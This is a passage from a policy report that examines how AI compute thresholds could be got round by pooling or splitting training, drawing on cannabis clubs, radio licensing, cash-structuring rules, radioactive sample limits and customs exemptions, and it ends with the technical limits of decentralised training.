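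These findings have not settled the political argument. A Cannabis Law Report interview with one of the evaluators shows that the federal interior minister was unconvinced. UKE's *Publications* lists a 2026 paper by Manthey, Radas and Kraus on an increase in cannabis-related hospital admissions after the reform. Such an increase could reflect more harmful use, or patients speaking more openly to doctors now that possession is legal.

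### Licensed growing clubs

People in Germany who do not want to grow cannabis at home can join a cultivation association, a non-commercial club that grows it for its members. The government said it allowed these clubs in order to shrink the illegal market and give users cannabis of known strength and purity. A club needs a licence and may have up to 500 members, all adults who live in Germany. Members may belong to only one club and must declare this in writing. The membership limit and the one-club rule still applied in June 2026, according to *Merkblatt zur Anlage A1* (2026), a leaflet from Berlin's licensing authority, the Landesamt für Gesundheit und Soziales.

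The licence also limits how much the club grows and distributes each year, based on what its members are likely to need. If membership changes, the authority can adjust the amount. A member may receive at most 50 grams a month, so the largest possible club could distribute

500 × 50 × 12 = 300,000 grams

or 300 kilograms a year. The government based its cost estimates on 3,000 clubs. If all of them had 500 members who took the maximum, they would distribute 900 tonnes, more than the evaluators' estimate of demand in the whole country. In practice, the second interim report found that clubs still played only a minor role.

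Lawmakers also worried that companwould combine many small clubs into one large farm. The Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Konsumcannabisgesetzes und des Medizinal-Cannabisgesetzes* (2024) proposed letting authorities refuse a licence if a club's growing area shares a building with another club's or lies very close to it. The idea came from a German rule on gambling arcades. The bill also barred clubs from hiring one contractor for several kinds of service, so that a company could not effectively run a club. According to the bill, these limits would keep cultivation small and non-commercial, as EU law required. Parliament amended the law in June 2024.

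Some states also limit the number of cannabis clubs. Bavaria allows at most one for every 6,000 inhabitants of a district, according to Gesetze Bayern's *Zulässige Anzahl an Cannabis-Anbauvereinigungen*.

### The Spanish clubs and the Ebers case

Spanish clubs had no licensing law to rely on. Spain's criminal code punishes anyone who grows or supplies drugs to promote other people's illegal use, but does not punish use itself. From the 1990s, the Supreme Court extended this exemption to small groups, so if several friends pooled their money and one of them bought drugs for all of them, the buyer did not count as a dealer.

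The court normally expected four conditions: the people were already regular users, they used the drugs in a closed place, the group was small and identifiable, and the amount was enough only for immediate use. Campaigners reasoned that people who could buy together could also grow together. In 1993, 150 members of an association in Catalonia met and decided to rent land where each participant would tend two plants. A notary would oversee the division of the harvest. A lower court acquitted the organisers, but the Supreme Court convicted them in 1997.

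Clubs nevertheless spread, and some provincial courts acquitted their organisers. The Ebers club, founded in Bilbao in 2010, registered with the Basque government. Its statutes, quoted in Spain's official gazette (BOE, 2018), committed it to following the Supreme Court's guidance on shared consumption. New members stated that they already used cannabis or had a relevant illness, and estimated how much they would need over six months. A hired gardener helped grow the cannabis. Members paid €10 to join and €2 a gram, and could receive no more than two grams a day.

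When police searched the club in November 2011, it had about 290 members. The provincial court acquitted five people because it found no profit and no supply to outsiders. The Supreme Court reversed the acquittal in Tribunal Supremo's *Sentencia 484/2015, de 7 de septiembre de 2015* (2015). The prosecutor had told the court that the club's limits implied 10.4 tonnes of cannabis every six months, but this was about a hundred times too high:

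290 × 2 × 180 = 104,400 grams, or about 104 kilograms

The smaller figure was still far more than a group of friends would use in an evening. The judges also based their decision on a "qualitative leap" between friends who share a purchase and a permanent organisation open to new members. A few people ran the club, and most of the others just paid and collected their cannabis. The organisers could not know what 290 people would do with it, and the judges held them responsible for creating the risk that some would pass it on.

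Operating without profit did not help the organisers. The judges reasoned that cannabis poses the same risk to public health whether the supplier sells it, gives it away or only covers costs. Profit can show that someone is supplying others, but it is not required for an act to count as supply.

The judges did not rule out small, closed groups whose members know one another, but they refused to set a maximum number of members. They said a list of conditions would resemble licence requirements, which a legislature should write. They pointed to Uruguay, where the law allows licensed clubs of up to 45 members.

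This division of roles also explains how Spain and Germany reached different results under the same EU rules. A 2004 EU decision requires member states to punish drug cultivation and supply, but exempts people who act only for their personal consumption as national law defines it. Spain's Tribunal Supremo doubted that a court could extend the definition to cover 290 people, while the German parliament wrote a definition that covers 500.

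The five Ebers organisers received prison sentences of three to eight months, according to ENCOD's *El Supremo tolera los pequeños clubes de cannabis*. The case then went to the Constitutional Court. In a second judgment, *Sentencia 91/2018, de 21 de febrero de 2018*, the Supreme Court again considered the club's activity criminal but revisited whether the organisers had mistakenly believed it was lawful. In *Sentencia 378/2020, de 8 de julio de 2020*, it held that another association also fell outside the shared-consumption doctrine.

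### Californian collectives

California let medical cannabis users combine their allowances. Voters legalised medical cannabis in 1996, and a law that took effect in 2004 set a basic allowance of eight ounces of dried cannabis and six mature or twelve immature plants per patient. The law also protected patients and their caregivers from state prosecution if they grew cannabis collectively. Federal law still banned all of this, as the US Supreme Court confirmed in *Gonzales v. Raich*.

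The legislature wanted to improve access, since many patients were too ill to garden or had nowhere to do it. According to the state attorney general's 2008 guidelines, a caregiver for three patients could grow 18 mature plants, and a collective could grow an amount tied to its membership. The law did not limit membership, so a collective of 1,000 patients could in principle grow 6,000 mature plants.

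California's cannabis collectives were not supposed to make a profit, but the larger ones ran shops that looked much like ordinary businesses. Most members did not help grow the cannabis, and in *People v. Colvin* (2012) an appeal court rejected the state's argument that they had to. California's protection for collectives ended in January 2019, a year after the state began licensing commercial growers. German lawmakers later required members of cannabis clubs to help with growing, which makes it harder for a few growers to supply hundreds of customers.

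### How the allowances add up

The table applies these rules to 45 people, the most Uruguay allows in a club. The middle column assumes that each person lives alone.

| System | 45 people separately | 45 people together |
|---|---|---|
| US home brewing | 4,500 gallons a year | No exemption for associations |
| California, until 2019 | 270 mature plants | 270 mature plants |
| Uruguay | 270 plants | 99 plants, with a licence |
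| Germany | 135 plants | Up to 27 kilograms a year, with a licence |

A per-person allowance does not limit the total, which grows with the number of people. If an AI law let each person use 10²² FLOP a year for training, a thousand people together could reach the EU's systemic-risk threshold, and ten thousand could reach California's.

A legislature can license a group that pools its members' allowances and set a separate limit for it, rather than allowing the full combined total or banning the group. Uruguay did this with cannabis clubs, allowing them barely a third of the plants that their members could grow separately. An AI law could similarly leave individuals alone but require whoever coordinates a shared training run to get a licence once the run passes a certain size.

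Pooled computing would be harder to license than pooled cannabis for two reasons. First, a cannabis club divides its harvest into portions no more potent than what members could grow at home, but a shared training run can produce a model that no participant could have trained alone. Second, pooled computing would be harder to inspect. Germany bars clubs from operating in homes, partly because the constitution's strong protection of the home would limit officials' power to enter, according to Brandenburg's LAVG. A volunteer training network would consist largely of computers in people's homes, so its regulator would have to rely on the coordinator's records.

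## How does radio law let millions of people transmit without a licence?

Radio signals add up without anyone coordinating them, whereas a thousand cannabis growers produce one large harvest only if someone organises them. A receiver picks up everything on its frequency at once, so a thousand transmitters that are each too weak to matter can together drown out a signal that someone needs. AI thresholds have a similar problem, because a graphics card that is harmless alone can form part of a much larger machine.

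In the United States, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) regulates civilian radio, and people generally need a licence to transmit. Yet almost every household has transmitters, such as Wi-Fi routers and wireless headphones. Part 15 of the FCC's rules lets anyone use these without a licence, as long as the devices meet its limits.

### Limits on each device

Part 15 limits the power of each device according to its frequency. A Wi-Fi router in the 2.4 GHz band may feed up to 1 watt to its antenna. A gadget that plays music from a phone through a car's FM radio may radiate only about 20 billionths of a watt, roughly 50 million times less, because it shares its band with broadcasters. The revoked federal order on AI similarly set a lower threshold for biological models than for others.

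Before selling a new router, the manufacturer has a laboratory test a sample and obtains a certificate from a body that the FCC recognises. One certificate covers every identical router, so buyers don't have to apply for anything.

Home computers also come under Part 15, because their circuits give off stray radio energy. The rules already separate domestic from industrial computers by how the manufacturer markets them. A computer for the home may give off only about a tenth as much stray power as one for business, since a neighbour's television may be just behind the wall. A manufacturer therefore gains nothing under Part 15 by passing off an industrial computer as a domestic one, whereas US export controls, which also depend on marketing, give manufacturers a reason to call a product a gaming card.

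The Code of Federal Regulations' *General conditions of operation* adds duties for whoever uses the device. The device must not cause harmful interference, and the user must accept interference from licensed stations and other unlicensed devices. If an FCC official says the device is causing harmful interference, the user must switch it off until the problem is fixed. Users gain no lasting right to a frequency, so the FCC can narrow the Part 15 exemption.

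Buyers learn of these conditions from a label, which includes the warning that the device "must accept any interference received" (Code of Federal Regulations, 2002). The conditions apply to anyone who operates the device, including someone who bought it second-hand.

Users can get around conditions that depend on a device's settings by changing those settings. In 2009 aviation officials found interference on the weather radar serving San Juan airport in Puerto Rico, and investigators traced it to outdoor transmitters run by wireless internet companies. Devices that share the radar's band are supposed to listen for radar and change channel when they detect it. The FCC later sought fines from several companies on the island for running transmitters with this feature switched off.

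### Radios built at home

Hobbyists who build transmitters cannot easily pay for laboratory tests, so the Code of Federal Regulations' *Home-built devices* waives approval for people who build five or fewer devices for personal use, as long as they do not market them or build them from a kit. Excluding kits avoids the problem firearms law had with ghost-gun kits.

The exception excuses builders from the paperwork but not from their duties. They must follow good engineering practice, meet the technical limits as far as they can, and switch off a device that causes harmful interference. An AI law could likewise excuse small developers from reports and audits while holding them responsible for harm. Most exemptions in today's AI laws instead remove the duty itself.

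### Amateur radio

People who want to transmit further can become licensed amateurs, as more than 700,000 Americans have. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Amateur Radio Service* lists the purposes of amateur radio, including emergency communication, technical progress and a supply of trained operators.

The entry-level examination has 35 questions, and candidates need 26 correct answers. The highest licence class requires two more examinations, for a total of 120 questions. Teams of at least three volunteers, all licensed amateurs, run the examinations. The questions for each examination come from a published pool at least ten times as large, so candidates can study all of them in advance.

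An amateur licence normally lasts ten years and allows transmissions of up to 1,500 watts on many frequencies, although beginners have lower limits on some of them. Amateurs must use no more power than they need. They may design and build their own equipment without FCC approval and talk to amateurs in most other countries.

In return, amateurs give up payment and much of their privacy. They may not transmit for money or on behalf of an employer, with a few exceptions such as emergency drills and teaching. They may not encode messages to hide their meaning. They must give their call sign at least every ten minutes during a conversation, and must let the FCC inspect the station on request. If an amateur's signal disrupts broadcast reception on well-designed receivers nearby, the amateur must stay off that frequency from 8 to 10:30 every evening and for part of Sunday.

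A club of at least four people can get a station licence, but its station has the same 1,500-watt limit as an individual's. A hundred members cannot combine their allowances into a 150,000-watt transmitter, although each may still run a separate station at home.

The rules are stricter for amplifier manufacturers, because buyers could use an amplifier to boost a citizens' band (CB) radio beyond its limit of a few watts. CB radios need no licence and use frequencies around 27 MHz. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, an amplifier must not work between 26 and 28 MHz or be easy to modify to do so. The amateur rules also cap amplification at 15 decibels, or about 32 times, and require the FCC to refuse approval to any amplifier that it finds people could use in other radio services. The test for modification is as vague as the "readily" test for gun kits, but it applies to a few manufacturers,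 who can ask whether a design passes before they sell anything.

### How interference adds up

Engineers compare signal strengths in decibels. If N transmitters reach a receiver with equal strength and independent signals, their combined power is higher than that of one transmitter by

10 × log₁₀ N decibels

Ten times as many transmitters therefore add 10 decibels, and twice as many add about 3. Suppose one device reaches a receiver at a hundredth of the power of the receiver's own background noise, which is 20 decibels below it:

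| Transmitters | Combined level compared with noise | Interference as a share of noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 decibels below | 1% |
| 10 | 10 decibels below | 10% |
| 100 | Equal | 100% |
| 1,000 | 10 decibels above | 1,000% |

Nobody in this example has broken a limit on individual devices, and no single owner could fix the problem by switching off.

Distance usually prevents this. In open air, a signal from a transmitter ten times as far away arrives with a hundredth of the power, so a receiver on the ground mostly picks up the few devices closest to it. Walls weaken signals further, and most devices transmit only part of the time. Limits on individual devices therefore work better than one would expect from the table. A satellite has less protection, because it is about equally far from every router in a city.

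### Coordination by database

In 2020 the FCC opened the 6 GHz band to Wi-Fi. Power companies, telephone companies and emergency services already used the band for microwave links between fixed antennas, and the FCC chose different ways to protect those links from indoor and outdoor Wi-Fi devices.

Low-power indoor routers need no coordination, because walls block much of their signal. To keep them indoors, the FCC requires them to have permanently attached antennas and run on mains power, and it bans weatherproof cases. Officials can check these requirements by inspecting the router, without having to see where it is used.

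Outdoor routers may use up to four times as much radiated power if they get permission from an automatic frequency coordination system. The router sends the system its location, antenna height and identity. The system looks up the licensed links nearby, calculates how much interference the router would cause to each, and replies with the channels and power levels the router may use. A router normally has to keep the predicted interference to at most a quarter of the receiver's noise, and must check again every day. The FCC approved seven companies' systems in February 2024.

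These systems assess each router separately. The FCC did not require them to add up the interference from all routers, since the nearest one usually causes most of it. To protect satellites, the FCC instead set a limit of an eighth of a watt on the power each outdoor router may send steeply upwards.

The 3.5 GHz band, which the US Navy uses for radar, has a stricter system. Transmitters must register with databases run by private companies. Every night the databases exchange records and calculate the combined interference at protected sites. Where the total would be too high, they lower the power of individual transmitters. This system can therefore limit the total interference from many unrelated users, but it requires each transmitter to report its location and follow instructions.

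### Satellite constellations

Regulators also set limits on combined interference from satellites. Geostationary satellites stay above one point on the equator, and many of them broadcast television. Constellations such as SpaceX's Starlink use thousands of lower satellites that move across the sky and sometimes transmit on the same frequencies. In 2000 the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency that coordinates radio use, adopted limits on the power that constellations could deliver to a geostationary network's receivers. It set one limit for each constellation and another for all of them together.

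The ITU derived the individual limits from the total limit by assuming that the equivalent of at most 3.5 constellations would operate at once. If interference added up linearly, four constellations at their individual limits would exceed the total limit by about 14%. The ITU acknowledged that the real sum is harder to predict because constellations have different orbits. Governments were supposed to hold consultation meetings to keep total interference within the limit.

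The United States abandoned this approach in several major frequency bands in April 2026. Under the FCC's *Modernizing Spectrum Sharing for Satellite Broadband* (2026), operators are to negotiate with one another, and limits apply if they do not agree. For example, a constellation may not make a geostationary link unavailable for more than an additional 0.1% of the time, or almost nine hours a year. It also may not transmit from within three degrees of a geostationary satellite's position in the sky.

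The FCC decided not to set a combined limit for all constellations. It said nobody knew which planned constellations would be built, and one based on the worst case would be too strict. Three constellations could in theory cause 26 extra hours of outages a year, but the FCC expects less because constellations also have to avoid interfering with each other.

The FCC had good reasons to replace limits based on designs from the 1990s. It estimated that constellations could carry 100% to 700% more data with the same number of satellites, though the estimate came from SpaceX and Amazon, which benefit from the change. But if many more constellations launch, each could obey the rules while total interference keeps rising. The FCC can respond by adding to the list of geostationary links that constellations must protect, and satellites already in orbit may then have to change how they transmit.

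### What AI law could borrow

Part 15, like export control, works through manufacturers instead of owners. AI law could do the same, and some proposals would build controls into the chips. This would burden users more than it does in radio. A router's owner barely notices the power limit because a weak signal still covers a house, but a gamer with a slowed graphics card would lose much of the performance they paid for.

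Conditions attached to the device could also work for AI. An owner might be free to use a powerful chip at home but have to register it before connecting it to a large cluster. The condition would also apply to later buyers, which would help when people resell cards to server companies. The regulator would still need a way to find people who ignore the condition, as the Puerto Rican transmitters showed.

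A licence for skilled amateurs would suit hobbyists and small research groups whose work is too large for a general exemption. After passing an exam, they could train models up to a higher limit without seeking permission each time. Studying for an exam can teach people to avoid accidents, which cause much radio interference, but the exam cannot detect whether someone intends to build a weapon. A ban on paid work would also exclude start-ups.

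Radio amateurs want a licence because transmitting at high power without one is illegal. Training an AI model at home is already legal in the United States, so a licensing scheme would initially take freedom away. Hobbyists would have to register and perhaps accept inspections in exchange for permission to do what they can do now. Licensing would make sense for them only if lawmakers were otherwise going to ban training at home.

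AI regulators have an advantage over radio regulators because scattered graphics cards can train a model together only if someone supplies the software and combines the results, whereas scattered routers can interfere with a receiver without any coordination. A law could license whoever coordinates the training, as Germany licenses cannabis clubs.

### Switching off a transmitter

Radio law can be permissive because its mistakes are usually reversible. People often notice interference when a television picture breaks up or a radar screen shows false echoes. Engineers can measure the signal, trace it to its source and tell the owner to switch the device off, which stops the interference. If the FCC sets a limit too high, it can lower the limit after complaints come in.

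Switching off the computers that trained a model doesn't stop copies of it from running elsewhere. Harm may also appear long after training ends, so enforcement that starts only after a complaint could come too late. Duties for the most dangerous AI models therefore have to begin before release, and for some risks before training.

A regulator that knows about a three-month training run has time to stop it before it finishes. Regulators can locate an illegal transmitter whenever someone uses it, but a training cluster is harder to identify because it draws electricity and gives off heat like any other data centre.

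## How does adding up small amounts defeat a legal line?

Wi-Fi routers add up by accident. People also divide large activities on purpose so that each part stays below a threshold. Lawmakers respond with aggregation rules, which count several small amounts as one. There are four common ways to divide an activity.

| What people divide | Example | Rule written against it |
|---|---|---|
| Transactions | A shopkeeper deposits $6,000 in cash at noon and $5,000 at four | The bank adds up the day's cash |
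| Time | The shopkeeper deposits $9,000 a day for a week | Spreading deposits to avoid a report is a crime |
| Persons or companies | A manufacturer puts each of its boilers in a separate company | Plants under common control count as one |
| Places | The shopkeeper deposits $3,000 at each of five branches | All branches count as one bank |

A developer could try any of these against a compute threshold. Today's AI laws already deal with splitting by location, but they handle splitting between companies less well.

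### Cash deposits above $10,000

Since the 1970s, US banks have had to report cash transactions of more than $10,000 to the Treasury, to help investigators trace money from crime and tax evasion. A report doesn't imply wrongdoing, and most of the roughly 20 million that banks file each year are about ordinary customers.

Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Aggregation*, a bank must treat several cash transactions as one if it knows that they are by or for the same person and total more than $10,000 in one business day. Cash deposited over a weekend counts towards the next business day. FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that collects reports of these transactions, gives an example in its guidance *Currency Transaction Report Aggregation*. If someone deposits $5,000 in a personal account and later $6,000 in an employer's, a bank that knows of both deposits must report $11,000, even though the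 money has two owners.

Businesses that share an owner are harder to classify. FinCEN presumes that separately incorporated businesses are separate persons, but not if the owner runs them as one. FinCEN's *Currency Transaction Reporting*, an earlier ruling, concerns a Mr Smith whose three businesses paid all their employees from one account and covered any shortage from their other accounts. Mixing money this way is evidence that the businesses are not separate.

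The daily total does not cover someone who deposits $9,000 on Monday and $9,000 on Tuesday, or who uses two unconnected banks. Congress dealt with this in 1986 by making structuring a crime. The U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* applies to anyone who splits transactions "for the purpose of evading" the reports, over any period and across any number of banks, but prosecutors have to prove that purpose.

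In 1994, the Supreme Court made it harder to prosecute people for splitting up cash transactions to avoid a report. Waldemar Ratzlaf owed a Nevada casino $160,000 and arrived with $100,000 in cash. When staff said they would have to report it, he rode from bank to bank in the casino's limousine, buying cashier's cheques for less than $10,000 each. The Court held that prosecutors had to prove he knew that splitting the money was illegal. Congress changed the law within months, and according to the Justice Department's *Criminal Resource Manual*, prosecutors now need to show only that the defendant meant to avoid the report.

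### Innocent people and structuring

The 1994 change also made it easier to punish people with nothing to hide. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) could ask a court to forfeit money it suspected someone of structuring, without charging the owner with a crime. In 2013 it took more than $35,000 from Terry Dehko, who ran a supermarket in Michigan and kept deposits small because the shop's insurance covered only $10,000 in cash. The same year it took about $33,000 from Carole Hinders, an Iowa restaurant owner whose mother had told her that smaller deposits saved the bank paperwork. The government eventually returned the money in both cases.

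Dehko had an innocent reason unrelated to the reports. Hinders did want to avoid them, so her conduct fit the wording of the offence even though she had earned her money legally. In 2017 the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration found that about nine out of ten of the structuring seizures it sampled involved money from legal sources.

The IRS announced in 2014 that it would stop seizing money from legal sources except in unusual cases. Congress made this binding in 2019. The IRS may now seize money for structuring only if the money came from a crime or the owner was hiding another crime, and owners can get a prompt court hearing. Congress did not change the offence, so someone who splits money from a legal source to avoid a report can still be prosecuted.

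An AI law that banned splitting a training run to avoid a threshold would raise similar problems. A research group might stop at 90% of the threshold because it had run out of money, or rent from two cloud companies because neither had enough chips. Both would look like evasion to an official who saw only the bills. The law would also have to distinguish splitting a large run from choosing to train a smaller model, which a threshold is supposed to allow.

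### Radioactive samples

Schools and hobbyists in the United States can buy tiny radioactive samples without a licence, for example to test a Geiger counter. The limit is 10 microcuries for caesium-137 and 1 microcurie for cobalt-60. A microcurie is 37,000 atomic decays per second.

The Code of Federal Regulations prohibits combining exempt samples above the limit "for purposes of producing an increased radiation level". A teacher may therefore keep several samples in a cupboard but may not put them together to make a stronger source. Officials need to show only that the person combined the samples to get more radiation, which is usually easier to infer from what the person built than an intent to avoid a licence.

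The rules also limit sellers, who are much easier to supervise than buyers. Commercial distributors need a licence, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Conditions of licenses* limits them to ten exempt quantities per transaction, each in its own package. A buyer could come back for ten more but would still be banned from combining them.

One exempt quantity can contain several materials if their shares of the limits add up to no more than one:

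q₁/L₁ + q₂/L₂ + … ≤ 1

Here q is the amount of each material and L is its limit. A sample with 4 microcuries of caesium-137 and 0.6 of cobalt-60 is exactly at the limit, since 0.4 + 0.6 = 1. The same method could help an AI law that has different thresholds for different risks. The revoked federal order used thresholds of 10²³ operations for biological models and 10²⁶ for others. If a developer trained a model with 6 × 10²² operations on biological data and 5 × 10²⁵ on everything else, it would reach 0.6 of the first threshold and 0.5 of the second. The total of 1.1 would put the model over a combined limit of 1.

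These rules depend on people obeying them in private. In 1994 David Hahn, a teenager in Michigan, tried to build a small nuclear reactor in his mother's garden shed using americium he had collected from about a hundred smoke detectors, which have a similar exemption. The authorities found out only by chance, and federal workers dismantled the shed the following year.

### Factories under common control

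Under the US Clean Air Act, a plant generally needs an operating permit if it could emit 100 tons or more of a regulated pollutant in a year. Officials normally calculate what the equipment would emit if it ran at full capacity all year, so an owner cannot avoid the threshold by spreading production over time. To stay below it, the owner must accept an enforceable limit on emissions.

Owners could still divide a plant between companies. To prevent this, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) counts facilities as one source if they are under common control, belong to the same industrial group and are on the same or adjacent land. It does not have to prove why the owner divided them.

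Both "control" and "adjacent" have caused disputes. EPA used to consider a wide range of business ties when deciding who controlled a plant. In a 2018 letter about a Pennsylvania landfill and a company that processed its gas, the agency narrowed the test to the power to dictate decisions that affect compliance with air-pollution rules. It concluded that the two businesses were separate, even though the gas company depended on the landfill.

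Summit Petroleum owned a gas-processing plant in Michigan and about 100 wells spread over 43 square miles. The plant alone emitted slightly less than 100 tons a year. EPA counted the plant and wells as one source because they worked together, but in 2012 a federal appeals court ruled that "adjacent" means physically close. Requiring physical closeness makes some sense for smoke, which mainly affects people nearby, but it would make little sense for AI training, because a network can connect distant sites and a finished model can do harm anywhere.

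### Parcels worth $800 or less

The rules discussed so far deal with people who combine or divide something. The US customs exemption for low-value parcels failed even though most buyers did neither.

Until 2025, goods worth up to $800 could enter the United States duty-free. The statute, reproduced in the Congressional Research Service's *Imports and the Section 321 (De Minimis) Exemption* (2025), applies the limit to goods "imported by one person on one day" and denies the exemption to anyone who splits a single order into lots to qualify. Someone who bought the maximum every day could import

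800 × 365 = $292,000

of goods a year. Few people came close, and the average parcel in fiscal year 2023 was worth $54. Online retailers such as Shein and Temu sent orders from China straight to millions of customers, each of whom was a different "person" under the law. If the limit had applied to sellers, a large retailer would have passed it within minutes.

The table's figures for 2013 and 2022 come from the Congressional Research Service, those for 2018 and 2021 from KPMG (2024), those for 2023 from Reuters, and those for 2024 from U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Indefinite Suspension of the De Minimis Exemption for Merchandise* (2026). Published figures for 2015 differ.

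| Fiscal year | Duty-free parcels (approximate) |
|---|---|
| 2013 | 120 million |
| 2015 | 134 to 153 million |
| 2018 | 410 million |
| 2021 | 771 million |
| 2022 | 685 million |
| 2023 | 1.05 billion |
| 2024 | 1.36 billion |

Parcels from China accounted for most of the growth between 2018 and 2021, according to KPMG. Serletis reports in *U.S. Section 321 Imports Surge* that Shein's US revenue rose from under $500 million in 2018 to over $3 billion in 2022.

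Congress created the exemption in 1938, with a limit of $1 for most goods, so that officials would not spend more collecting a duty than it brought in. At a hearing on the bill, a congressman asked about a traveller who brought $4.75 worth of English china back from Canada. The Treasury's lawyer replied that an official could refuse the exemption to someone who did this every day and sold the china. Officials kept card indexes to help them decide. In 1951 lawmakers worried that a higher limit would encourage foreign mail-order businesses, and the Treasury assured them that it could reduce the exemption if that happened.

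Congress raised the limit to $200 in 1993 and to $800 in 2016, the second time partly to promote trade. By 2024 more than a billion parcels were arriving each year, and the shipping documents often did not identify the final recipient, so officials often could not check whether one person had imported more than the limit in a day.

### The end of the customs exemption

President Trump ended the exemption for goods from China in May 2025 and for the rest of the world on 29 August. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the emergency law he had used did not authorise tariffs. The Court did not consider the parcel exemption, and Trump continued the suspension the same day. In June the customs agency also suspended the exemption under its own powers. One rule covers most parcels, and U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Indefinite Suspension of the De Minimis Exemption for Mail Shipments*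 (2026) covers those sent by post.

A Michigan car-parts seller challenged the president's suspension of the exemption and lost in August 2026. Axios' *Trump wins legal battle to keep cheap imports subject to tariffs* (2026) described the ruling as a win for the president's trade agenda after the earlier defeat. The U.S. Court of International Trade reasoned in *Axle of Dearborn, Inc. v. Dep't of Com* (2026) that the exemption is a "privilege" and that the emergency law lets the president nullify privileges involving foreign property. Congress has also repealed the exemption from 1 July 2027, so a successful appeal would restore it only until then. Gifts worth up to $100 and travellers' goods worth up to $200 remain exempt.

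The customs agency considered narrower measures. It could have kept the exemption and required more information about each parcel, but this would have added work without raising revenue. It could also have excluded only some goods from the exemption, but it expected importers to get around this.

Shippers and buyers adapted. S&P Global (2025) found that the average shipment from China grew from 0.34 standard containers in April 2025 to 2.04 in July, as businesses went back to sending goods in bulk. By mid-December the government had collected more than $1 billion on 246 million parcels, according to Supply Chain Dive. That is only about $4 per parcel, but customs data suggested that Americans were buying less (Buchwald, *$1 billion in de minimis tariff revenue has been collected*).

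The original reason for the exemption had also weakened. In 1948 consultants estimated that handling one dutiable parcel sent by mail cost the government $1.59, more than the value of the goods then exempt. U.S. Customs and Border Protection now says that electronic filing has made the cost of collecting duty negligible. An exemption for home computers would face the same risk if it were justified mainly by the cost of inspecting them, because software might one day make inspection cheap.

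### What each test must prove

Besides intent and common control, some laws use "acting in concert" as a test for adding people's holdings together. Under Britain's Takeover Code, anyone who acquires 30% of the votes in a listed company must normally offer to buy everyone else's shares. The Code counts two investors with 16% each as having passed that level if they have an agreement or understanding, even an informal one, to cooperate in gaining control. It does not add their holdings together if they buy the same shares only because both think the company is cheap.

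Under cumulative counting, the law chooses a unit, such as a person, a seller or an AI model, and adds up everything that belongs to it. The count does not depend on an agreement, an owner or a motive.

| Test | What officials must prove | Records they need | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | Someone split the activity to avoid a duty | Patterns of transactions, messages, testimony | Innocent behaviour can look the same |
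| Common control | One person or company can direct all the parts | Ownership records, contracts, evidence of who takes decisions | Does not cover independent partners |
| Acting in concert | The participants agreed to pursue a shared aim | Agreements, messages, public announcements | Does not cover people who act separately |
| Cumulative counting | The total is above the limit | A complete record of every amount and what it counts towards | Requires the most data, and may reduce privacy |

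Only cumulative counting could have limited the parcel trade, because the buyers were not trying to evade anything, had no common owner and did not know one another. But the government applied its count to each buyer, even though it had little information about buyers and a few large sellers accounted for much of the trade's growth.

### A company that splits its own work

Common control is the best test for a company that divides a training run between subsidiaries. Officials would not have to prove a motive, and most of the evidence would already exist in company registers, contracts and cloud bills. The test would not need to require the sites to be close together. It would also have little effect on hobbyists, who rarely own several companies.

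California's SB 53 adds up affiliates' revenue but does not mention their compute. If two subsidiaries each used 6 × 10²⁵ operations on the same model, the parent could argue that neither had reached the 10²⁶ threshold. A court might well reject that argument, but the legislature could rule it out by adding a sentence that counts affiliates' compute together.

A company might instead pay a nominally independent firm to do half the training. Under EPA's narrower idea of control, officials could ask who had the power to decide how the model was trained. A structuring offence would also help with arrangements designed to hide that power. The 2019 reform suggests limiting its penalties to developers who concealed a run that should have had oversight, so that a small laboratory does not lose its computers over an unusual pattern of rentals.

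### Strangers who cooperate openly

Tests of intent and control work poorly when volunteers train a model together. The volunteers may have announced the project publicly and have no wish to avoid a threshold, and none of them controls the others' computers.

It would be easy to prove that participants acted in concert, because they agreed to cooperate when they installed the project's software and joined the run. As with New York's RAISE Act, it would be harder to decide what legal duties each member has. Someone who lent a graphics card for one evening would belong to the same regulated group as the people who designed the model.

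Counting all the compute that goes into the model works better. The coordinator normally needs to know roughly how much work the contributors have done, and can report the total to officials without naming the contributors. Legal duties can then fall on whoever combines the work, as they do on people who combine radioactive samples and workshops that finish their customers' guns. Volunteers would have no duties unless they helped to run the project.

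This depends on officials being able to identify a coordinator. A project with no one in charge would leave them with thousands of contributors, each well below any personal limit. Customs officials faced a similar problem with parcels, and the government responded by ending the exemption for everyone.

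## Can personal machines be pooled into a frontier training run?

No one has yet pooled personal machines into a frontier training run. The largest decentralised run so far, Covenant-72B, fell far short of the frontier and ran on data-centre chips. But newer methods let distant computers train a model together over ordinary internet connections, and the main obstacle to a much larger run is now gathering enough hardware.

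### Why chips need fast links

When a developer trains a model on many chips, each group of chips usually holds a copy of the model and works on a different part of the data. After each batch, every copy calculates a proposed change to each of its parameters, called a gradient. The copies average their gradients and make the same update, so they stay identical. Since there is one gradient for each parameter, every exchange involves about as many numbers as the model has parameters.

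Chips in a data centre can finish an update in less than a second. According to Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, their links carry hundreds of gigabits per second, with delays of a few millionths of a second. A typical home connection uploads about 60 megabits per second. Epoch AI calculated what that would mean for DeepSeek v3, with its 671 billion parameters. Sending and receiving 32 bits for each parameter would take

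2 × 671 × 10⁹ × 32 ÷ (60 × 10⁶) ≈ 716,000 seconds

or about eight days. DeepSeek v3 needed about 235,000 updates, so the exchanges alone would last more than 5,000 years.

In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare*, Epoch AI researcher Ege Erdil gave several reasons why training a frontier model on a network of ordinary computers is almost impossible. One is that a faster connection would still leave some delay, because signals in optical fibre travel at only two-thirds of the speed of light.

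Home computers are also unreliable, and volunteers can switch them off whenever they like. In conventional training, every chip has to finish its part of an update before the next update can begin, so one broken chip can stop the whole run. Meta's run for Llama 3.1 405B had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, even though it used a single, professionally managed cluster.

### Fewer and smaller messages

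DiLoCo, a method that Arthur Douillard and colleagues published in 2023, reduces how often sites need to exchange data. Each site starts with the same copy of the model, trains it alone for many updates, and then sends only the overall change to its copy. The sites average their changes, apply the result to the shared model and start again from the new version.

In the DiLoCo experiments, sites could work alone for up to 500 updates between exchanges with only a small loss of quality. In the DeepSeek example, this would cut the time spent on exchanges from more than 5,000 years to about 11. Rounding each number to 4 bits instead of 32 would cut it further, to about 16 months.

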